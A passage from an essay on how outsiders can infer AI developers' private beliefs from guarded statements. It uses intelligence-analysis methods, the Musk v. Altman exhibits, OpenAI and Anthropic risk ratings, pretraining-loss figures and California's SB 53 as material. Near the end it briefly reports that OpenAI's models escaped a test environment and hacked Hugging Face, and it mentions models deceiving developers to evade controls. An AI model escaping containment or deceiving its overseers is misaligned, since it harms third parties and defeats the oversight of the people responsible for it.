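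An outsider can also go wrong by choosing the suspicious passage after reading the card. Suppose a card has 40 standing sentences whose absence would look bad, and the company drops each for innocent reasons 5% of the time. The chance that at least one will be missing is then 87%, so an outsider looking for a suspicious omission will usually find one. It is better to choose the passage in advance or to judge the card as a whole. Schweitzer's analysts could apply a version of the second approach to things that hadn't happened, by asking how likely it was that only the reported events would occur if a given hypothesis was true.

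Outsiders can also count one cause twice. Suppose a reporter asks the invented developer about the missing sentence and the spokesperson refuses to comment. If a refusal is three times as likely from a company that holds the belief as from one that doesn't, the estimate rises from 31% to 57%. But a lawyer may have told staff to make no general claims about dangerous capabilities, which would explain both the deletion and the refusal. The spokesperson would then be likely to refuse anyway, perhaps 88% of the time if the company holds the belief and 80% if it doesn't. That ratio is 1.1, so the estimate rises only to 33%.

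The CIA's analysts had a rule to rate only one of any overlapping items. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk gives an example in which one analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic probe about a possible war with China and another lists a war-related contact between American and Soviet officials. Both mean the same event, so it should count once. Ten news stories about one missing sentence should also count as one item.

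If the developer had kept the sentence, the outsider's estimate should have fallen from 10% to 5%. Some readers would take either the sentence or its absence as evidence of a cover-up, so they can't learn from the card whether there was one. Heuer sensibly warns analysts not to dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few, but he accepts that they may reject the idea after a systematic search finds nothing.

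Even a sound inference goes out of date. Zlotnick points out that governments make new decisions, so even if Soviet leaders were honest in the summer of 1962 when they said their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, their assurances would have become weaker evidence with time. Developers can change their minds even faster, because they keep running tests.

### Which remedies work?

Analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's best-known remedy for one-sided reading, has done poorly in tests, although he calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and deletes items that don't help to separate the hypotheses. The analyst then generally favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

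*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report the same experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in that method. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 of the man's characteristics (such as which languages he spoke), and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

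| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The trained analysts were much better at recognising which facts were useful, but the differences in the accuracy of the groups' conclusions were not statistically significant. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Only five of the trained analysts followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment tested the method as analysts use it in practice.

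The method could mislead an analyst about the dropped sentence. Its omission fits both a hidden belief and routine editing, so the analyst might delete it from the table as useless, even though it is four times as probable if the company holds the belief. To avoid this, the analyst could write a probability in each cell instead of a plus or minus, which Heuer's chapter mentions as an optional refinement.

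Mandel and colleagues had more success with arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. Averaging random numbers also reduced the error considerably, because averages are less extreme, but only averaging the analysts' figures improved the ranking of the tribes.

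Adjusting the totals would barely change the estimate for the dropped sentence, where there are only two possibilities. When the analysts judged whether the captive was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities already added up to nearly 100%. But an outsider could easily ask two colleagues to estimate the omission rates separately and then average the answers.

Dhami and colleagues recommend considering the opposite, which has better experimental support. In a 1984 study, people who imagined how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way became less likely to dismiss evidence against their views. Outsiders could do this by drafting what they would have written if the developer had kept the sentence.

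Some evidence also supports writing the estimates down. In August 1969, six CIA analysts put the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China the next month at between 20% and 85%. Each week in September, they gave an intuitive estimate and also rated individual events, from which the organisers calculated a second estimate using Bayes' rule. The Soviet Union did not attack, and for five of the six analysts the calculated estimate had always been lower than the intuitive one. Fisk counts this in favour of the calculation, but any procedure that produced lower numbers would have done well that month.

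The record also made it possible to check whether analysts had ignored crucial facts, as they had accused one another of doing before the trial. It showed that one analyst thought a visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was irrelevant, while another thought it was a strong sign that there would be no war.

### What to compare a passage with

Comparing a developer's new card with its old ones controls for house style, but a change in wording may still come from a new template or a new lawyer. Comparing developers helps identify causes that affect the whole industry. If three companies drop similar sentences in the same month, a new law is a better explanation than each company privately changing its beliefs. Wording is harder to compare across companies because they define their thresholds differently.

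An outsider can also compare what one company tells different audiences at about the same time, as with Hubinger's post and Anthropic's prospectus. Differences between such statements can show what the company prefers not to tell investors, but not that anyone's belief has changed.

All these comparisons are between one statement and another. Hiring costs money, so it can be a useful check on what a company writes. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device. One advertisement mentioned imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product, and another mentioned running AI models directly on the device. OpenAI also had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, while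 Anthropic, which had no such project, had none.

The advertisements also gave evidence of the companies' priorities. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. But openings show whom a company still wants to hire, not who already works there, so an outsider shouldn't conclude that these companies had lost interest in research. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

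The absence of advertisements can be misleading too. xAI was advertising 27 jobs labelling or otherwise preparing training data, while other developers had no dedicated openings of this kind. The other developers also rely on human labelling, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. Google DeepMind advertised few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff sell its models.

Job advertisements are better evidence of what a company plans to build than of how dangerous it thinks its models are. In the invented case, suppose the outsider finds that the developer has begun advertising for biosecurity specialists. A company that believed its model had crossed a biological threshold might do this 50% of the time, and one that was only preparing for later models might do it 30% of the time. The outsider's estimate would then rise from 31% to 43%. If the outsider looked and found no such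 advertisement, the estimate should instead fall to 24%, or less far if the company usually hires such people through contractors.

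## Have AI developers' guarded statements matched their private views?

An outsider who has estimated a developer's private belief still needs to check the estimate. AI developers have no equivalent of the German archive that George used. But a lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over emails and diary entries, former directors and executives have described what they thought at the time, and companies have occasionally published data they had long kept private. These sources are enough to check a few cases, though several can't be scored.

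### OpenAI's early promises

When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it described itself as a non-profit with no need to make a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Most readers took this as a lasting commitment to openness.

Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, but wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's first lawsuit.

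OpenAI's 2015 articles of incorporation may have hinted that it would become less open. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, quotes them as saying that OpenAI would distribute its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". But lawyers add such phrases by habit, and nobody has shown that this one reflected a plan to become secretive. Knowing the intended audience of the launch announcement would have been more useful to readers. While drafting it, Musk told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that its "whole point" was to attract top talent, and people who might join a research lab like to publish. OpenAI announced the change in April 2018, writing in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

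In February 2018, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave its board but continue to donate and advise. It said his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict" because Tesla, his car company, was becoming more focused on AI. News reports mostly repeated this explanation. It was incomplete but true, since Musk had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla the previous June.

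The court exhibits show that the founders had also fought over control. In September 2017 they were negotiating a for-profit company, and one proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, objected that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk had already stopped his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and threatened to cut his involvement to almost nothing if it didn't change.

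An outsider couldn't have inferred a dispute from the announcement, because OpenAI could have used the same words about a friendly departure. The dispute became public in 2023, when people who knew about it talked to reporters.

### Brockman's diary

The best-known document from the lawsuit concerns OpenAI's commitment to being a non-profit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, a colleague told Musk in September 2017 that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if OpenAI became a b-corp (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

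Musk's lawyer took this as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances. The note is a rare record of a person deciding how guarded to be, but by itself it fits an undecided person at least as well as a dishonest one. Brockman seems to have thought he couldn't honestly promise to keep the non-profit, so he didn't want to. If so, someone who heard him avoid the question that month should have inferred that he hadn't made up his mind.

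Musk's lawyers quoted other entries to argue that his co-founders secretly had different plans. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's lawyers replied that the extracts were "staged for maximum misrepresentation" and came from hundreds of pages of personal reflection. OpenAI also argued that Musk had never truly treated it as an independent non-profit. The exhibits give this some support. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk suggested that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. In September 2017 he wrote that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp". That month, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. The founders therefore had no single private view for an outsider to infer, although OpenAI was presented publicly as simply a non-profit.

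The trial didn't settle what the founders had intended. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits. A week earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no smoking-gun document.

### "Not consistently candid"

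On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, writing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Outsiders guessed at a dangerous research breakthrough, a dispute about safety, financial wrongdoing or personal misconduct. The next day an OpenAI executive told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. But speculation about a breakthrough continued after Reuters reported a few days later that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*.

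Later evidence suggests that the board meant what it wrote. Before the dismissal, Sutskever, then a director, sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Helen Toner, another director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the guess about safety wasn't entirely wrong.

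Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar testimony at the trial. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

The board used mild wording, but it identified its actual complaint. Outsiders would have done best to read "not consistently candid" as "we think he deceived us" and infer nothing more, since those who looked for a secret event behind the phrase were mostly misled.

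Altman disputes the board's account. Asked about the phrase in court, he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason", according to the Daily Journal. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he also testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board. Most of the witnesses against him were describing quarrels from years earlier. The memo is better evidence because Sutskever wrote it at the time, but it shows his opinion of Altman, which could have been unfair.

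*What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, a 2024 forum essay, argued that OpenAI was making conflicting promises to recruits, investors, regulators and the public, so people should ignore its words and watch its actions. It argued that those actions looked like those of an ordinary fast-growing startup whose managers thought AI was "not actually that scary". One commenter objected that Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

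The exhibits support the commenter's claim about 2015. In June of that year, Altman privately told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in October he proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous. But the essay was about what OpenAI's leaders thought nine years later, which those emails can't establish.

### Ratings given as a precaution

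Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this capability in earlier models. It wrote that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had the capability. Some readers took the statement as an admission that the model was dangerous, and others as marketing.

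Anthropic's policy allowed for stricter safeguards than the company was sure it needed, so "cannot rule out" was close to a technical term meaning that the tests had not provided enough reassurance. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that its modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to make something like Covid, but that the company wasn't claiming to know this for sure. His language was more vivid than the official statement, but he described the same uncertainty.

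OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025 it chose to treat ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence. In February 2026 it gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it lacked evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, according to The Biggish, a technology site.

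Both companies later made more worrying statements about newer models. Within seven months of that rating, OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, the level above High. These later statements don't show that the precautionary ratings expressed a well-founded private alarm. When each model is more capable than the last, some later model will probably cross any given threshold, so a company that hedged would look far-sighted whether it did so because its staff were frightened or because its lawyers insisted.

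There is no public record of what the decision-makers thought in the week they made each decision, so we can't check these statements against their private views. We can say only that the statements are consistent with honest uncertainty.

Outsiders could have learned more from plain forecasts the companies had already published. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. In June, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. Anyone who had read these forecasts should have changed their estimates much less when the hedged announcements came out.

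Careful wording can also reassure people more than it should. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Some early supporters, including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, came away from private conversations believing the company had committed not to push the frontier. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its rivals' best models. Some employees have since said the company never made an explicit commitment. Without a record of the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the supporters misunderstood, the company changed its mind or someone misled them.

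### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was much less guarded. The company said that the unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. Altman dismissed this as fear-based marketing, but he was inferring a motive, and others could reasonably infer that Anthropic had taken a technical lead.

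The second inference required little guesswork. As Ding points out, Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark results alongside the warning, so rivals could learn about its abilities directly. Anthropic withheld details of unfixed flaws, which it reported to the software's makers through coordinated disclosure. We would expect this of a company worried about attackers, and outsiders could check the claims once the makers had issued fixes.

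OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the danger was real. Shortly after the announcement, it expanded a programme that gave trusted security specialists special access to its models. The programme had existed since February, so Anthropic may not have prompted the expansion. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

None of this tests Altman's accusation, because a company can sincerely believe that its model is dangerous and also enjoy the publicity. Restricting access is better evidence of sincerity than the wording of the announcement, because it meant giving up revenue. But scarcity can also be good advertising, and Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Its internal discussions from that April would help settle the question, but they aren't public.

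### Behind Anthropic's redactions

Independent evaluators occasionally see what a developer has withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

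*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the main findings of an 11-week assessment in which evaluators interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other developers' models.

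METR, which saw the redacted evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redactions therefore seem to have hidden sensitive data rather than a settled belief. Nobody could have worked this out from the redactions alone, and an outsider might have assumed that they hid a clear and alarming answer.

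Some readers tried to identify the unreleased models in METR's chart. In a series of forum posts, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) guessed from the timing and score that "Model 4" belonged to the Mythos family. The guess is sensible, but nobody can check it until Anthropic identifies the model.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's executives had been making bold forecasts for years. Dario Amodei wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. Sceptics suspected that such forecasts were sales talk. If so, we would expect the company's staff to be noticeably less optimistic when asked.

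In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said that some tasks now took them a quarter of the time or less.

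A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that it surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, and that the two groups held similar views of what AI could already do. This is mild evidence against the idea that most staff know about a startling secret ability, although they may have answered only about publicly available models.

The results count against the suspicion that Anthropic's optimism was only for customers, but there are reasons for caution. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. The respondents were also answering their employer's questions, many presumably own its shares, and Anthropic published the results ten days before its prospectus. Most respondents don't make the company's decisions, so the survey doesn't directly measure the company's private belief as defined earlier. The main findings are about abilities,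 productivity and jobs, so they can't confirm Hubinger's statement that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the staff's answers beforehand. Anyone who had believed Amodei's public forecasts would have come close, without interpreting any guarded statements.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. For years outsiders argued about whether pretraining had stopped producing better models. In November 2024 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That same month Altman posted that "there is no wall".

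Two years later OpenAI published the figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −average of ln(p).

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives an average loss per token, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

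In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So people who suspected a plateau were right about the pretraining of most models OpenAI released in that period, but wrong if they concluded that AI itself had stalled. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against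 a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from training done after pretraining. Altman's denial was therefore fair as a description of overall progress but would have misled anyone asking about pretraining.

Raschka had said throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, and he took the data as confirmation. The 2026 figures show that further improvement was possible, but most of OpenAI's improvement came after he made that claim.

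Outsiders who correctly suspected the plateau relied on former staff, press reports and the models' behaviour, such as how well the models answered questions about recent events. By early 2026 some thought that GPT-5.2 might still use GPT-4o's pretrained model. The similar losses fit this guess but don't prove it, since two different models can have similar losses.

OpenAI's silence might also have been a clue. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a chart of the model's loss on the company's own code, but OpenAI seems to have published nothing comparable for later models until November 2026. A reader who took the missing figures as bad news would have been right for nearly three years, then wrong for nine months, because OpenAI stayed silent after the loss began to fall quickly. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position,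 and that disadvantage would explain the silence whether the results were good or bad.

It is less clear whether anyone foresaw the acceleration. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it matched what people already knew. Around March, Brockman had described a new model as the result of two years of research, and it was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during that time. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used computing power it hadn't previously been able to use well. The explanation is plausible, and gw fairly complains that METR should have considered it. But gw wrote it after seeing the graph, when many old remarks would have looked like clues.

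In April 2026 Pachocki told reporters that progress had been "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to Tokenfeed. The promise proved accurate, at least for pretraining, but executives promise large improvements at most launches, so it gave readers little reason to change their estimates. His admission that progress had been slow was also accurate, and more unusual.

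Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement. It also notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that a change in how models divide text into tokens could affect the comparison. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures, and Kaplan (2026) did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI's post. Anthropic's loss had also fallen over time. A reader who had applied the unravelling argument to Anthropic's silence during those twelve days would have wrongly suspected a plateau.

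### How the cases came to light

| Public statement | What outsiders inferred | What came out later | What would have informed an outsider best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015: it will encourage researchers to publish | A lasting commitment to openness | Founders privately expected to share less later | Its 2018 charter |
| OpenAI, February 2018: Musk is leaving to avoid a potential conflict | Mostly the stated reason | There was also a fight over control | People who knew about the dispute |
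| OpenAI's board, November 2023: Altman was "not consistently candid" | A breakthrough, a safety dispute or misconduct | Directors thought he had deceived them | The statement, read literally but more strongly |
| Anthropic, March 2023: it will be "thoughtful" about frontier capabilities | Some supporters saw a promise not to push the frontier | Claude 3 Opus; no record of the original intention | Unknown |
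| Anthropic, May 2025, and OpenAI, July 2025 and February 2026: precautionary ratings | Real danger, or marketing | More worrying ratings for later models; no record of private views | Earlier plain forecasts |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview is too dangerous for general access | Real danger, marketing or a technical lead | OpenAI reported similar abilities; no record of Anthropic's motives | Benchmark results and the limits on access |
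| Anthropic, October 2024 onwards: bold forecasts | Sincere belief, or sales talk | Most staff who responded were very optimistic too | The forecasts themselves |
| OpenAI, November 2024: "there is no wall" | Some suspected a plateau in pretraining | Little improvement until 2026, then a rapid one | Former staff, press reports and the models' behaviour |
| Anthropic, November 2026: redactions in METR's assessment | Guesses about unnamed models | METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous | A reviewer with access |

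Guarded wording was the best guide to private views only in the case of OpenAI's board, and even there most people misread it. In the other cases, outsiders learned more from plain statements, actions that involved a sacrifice, or people who knew what had happened.

These cases are in the table because a later record exists or because the statement was prominent enough for people to argue about it, so they are not a random sample of the thousands of guarded sentences that developers have published. Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that seemed to contradict OpenAI's promises, and Field then marked the most important ones with an asterisk. Both were unlikely to pick an email that merely agreed with a press release. The ExxonMobil documents became famous in much the same way.

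An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 guarded statements conceal a contrary belief. Evidence of the private view comes out for 20% of these, because someone sues or complains, but for only 2% of the other 900. The public then learns about 20 cases of concealment and 18 cases without concealment. More than half of the known cases involve concealment, although only 10% of all the guarded statements do.

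Voluntary disclosures probably have the opposite bias. Anthropic could have kept its survey private if the staff had been gloomy about its products. OpenAI published its loss figures only after they had begun to improve quickly.

The cases can't provide an accuracy rate like George's 81%. Someone could count the board's statement and the pretraining plateau as successes for outsiders, and the two early OpenAI announcements as failures. Even if the cases were a random sample, two successes in four would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%. A stricter judge could also reasonably count the board's statement as a failure, since so many people looked for a hidden event.

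All four of those cases also concern OpenAI, and the same few people appear in most of them, so they provide less evidence than four unrelated cases would. George at least had wartime reports in which analysts had recorded their inferences. Few readers of AI developers' statements have recorded theirs with a date and a probability, so even a complete archive of the companies' private beliefs would not be enough to score most of these readers.

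## What can regulators and other overseers do with such inferences?

Once a regulator acts on how companies word their statements, companies have a reason to word them differently. Inferences that used to work may then fail, and everyone else who relied on the old wording loses information too.

### Companies that know who is reading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If its reviewers find an annual report unclear, they write to the company, and the SEC later publishes the letters. *The SEC’s Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* (Li, Rogo and colleagues, 2023) searched the letters from 2004 to 2019 for references to earnings calls. In 2015, for example, reviewers told Barnes Group, a manufacturer, that its annual report lacked managers' views on future trends, and pointed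 out that the managers had discussed several such trends on a call that February. The share of companies that received a letter citing a call rose from about 0.4% in 2004 to a peak of 11.6% in 2014.

Li and colleagues compared companies that received such a letter with similar companies whose letters didn't mention a call. Afterwards, executives in the first group said significantly less on their calls and covered fewer topics, and share prices took longer to reflect the news in earnings announcements. The difference appeared only after the letters arrived, so these executives probably weren't already starting to say less. But reviewers cited calls more often when a company had been in the news or had just been through an eventful quarter, and such companies may have had other reasons to say less.

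About 80% of the letters cited managers' prepared presentations, and a company can easily leave a prepared remark out next time. Reviewers were also more likely to cite what a company had volunteered on a call when its annual report contained more uncertain words and had a more negative tone.

Companies adapt to software as well. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), used the SEC's download records to estimate how often programs rather than people were reading a company's filings. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors began using it to measure tone automatically. Companies with many machine readers then started to avoid those words, but not the words that only an older, general-purpose list counted as negative. If their business had simply improved, we would expect both kinds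 of word to become rarer.

An AI developer could adapt its wording to a regulator's checks more easily than most companies could. If a regulator's program flagged "cannot rule out", the developer could run the same program on its drafts and rephrase every flagged sentence, without anyone at the company changing their mind about the model.

### Should a regulator penalise hedges?

If a regulator inspected every developer that hedged about a dangerous capability, a developer that was honestly unsure would have to either admit its doubt and be inspected or write an unqualified reassurance.

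An invented example shows what readers could lose. Suppose 20% of developers privately think their model is probably over a danger threshold. Without the inspections, 60% of those developers and 20% of the others hedge. With the inspections, the figures fall to 10% and 5%.

| | Hedging has no consequences | Hedging brings an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all developers that hedge | 28% | 6% |
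| Probability that a developer is worried, if it hedges | 43% | 33% |
| Probability that a developer is worried, if it doesn't hedge | 11% | 19% |

Hedges become somewhat weaker evidence of worry, but plain reassurances lose more of their value as evidence. Before the inspections, a reader who saw a card without a hedge lowered their estimate from 20% to 11%. Afterwards, such a card barely changes the estimate, because almost nobody hedges any more.

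If overseers ignore hedges, they reward evasion. A developer that knows it has a problem can write one vague phrase, such as "cannot rule out", and later say truthfully that it warned everyone. A ban on false statements makes this more tempting, because a prosecutor can rarely prove that such a phrase was false.

Both arguments are sound, so much depends on what consequences a developer faces for hedging. A regulator could ask which measurement would settle the matter and when the company expects to have it. These questions would burden an honest developer very little, because a company that is really unsure should be able to answer them.

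A developer could also protect itself with a uniform "no comment" policy, refusing to answer a whole class of questions whatever the answers are. American intelligence agencies do this with the Glomar response, in which they neither confirm nor deny that they have certain records. If a developer always refuses, each refusal has a likelihood ratio of one, so it gives listeners no evidence about the answer. But the policy fails if the developer makes exceptions for good news. If it says "no" whenever it truthfully can and "no comment" otherwise, listeners soon learn that "no comment" means yes.

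Frontier developers would struggle to keep to a policy of never discussing unreleased models. OpenAI announced what Astra might be able to do before releasing it, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview, so neither can claim that it never discusses them. A uniform refusal would also hide emergencies along with routine results. It makes more sense for the regulator to have a policy of never confirming whom it is inspecting. Inspections would then do less harm to a company's reputation, and companies would have less reason to stop hedging.

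### What California requires

An overseer with the power to demand answers can rely much less on the wording of public statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind California's law, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than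 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

California bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. To punish a wrong statement, the state may therefore need evidence of what the company privately believed, and public wording alone can't provide it. Legislators added this exemption late. An Assembly analysis lists it among several changes that weakened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

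The law also limits redactions in the documents it requires developers to publish. A developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away the secret. If a redaction is labeled a trade secret, readers have less reason to suspect that it hides a failed safeguard, but the developer chooses the label and nobody has to check it before publication.

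Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years. This may be the most useful provision for testing inferences about guarded statements, because an investigator in 2030 could read what a company removed in 2026. But staff who know this may write more carefully, as newer members of the Fed's committee did once they expected publication.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised information about them. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around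 controls, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, didn't apply to the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. If the first annual summary contains no incidents, that will show only that the office reviewed no reports that met the law's definition of an incident, and a model could still have escaped.

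Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't specifically require them to report how many times an internal model has acted outside its container, which is the figure Casar wanted from Anthropic.

### A required field left blank

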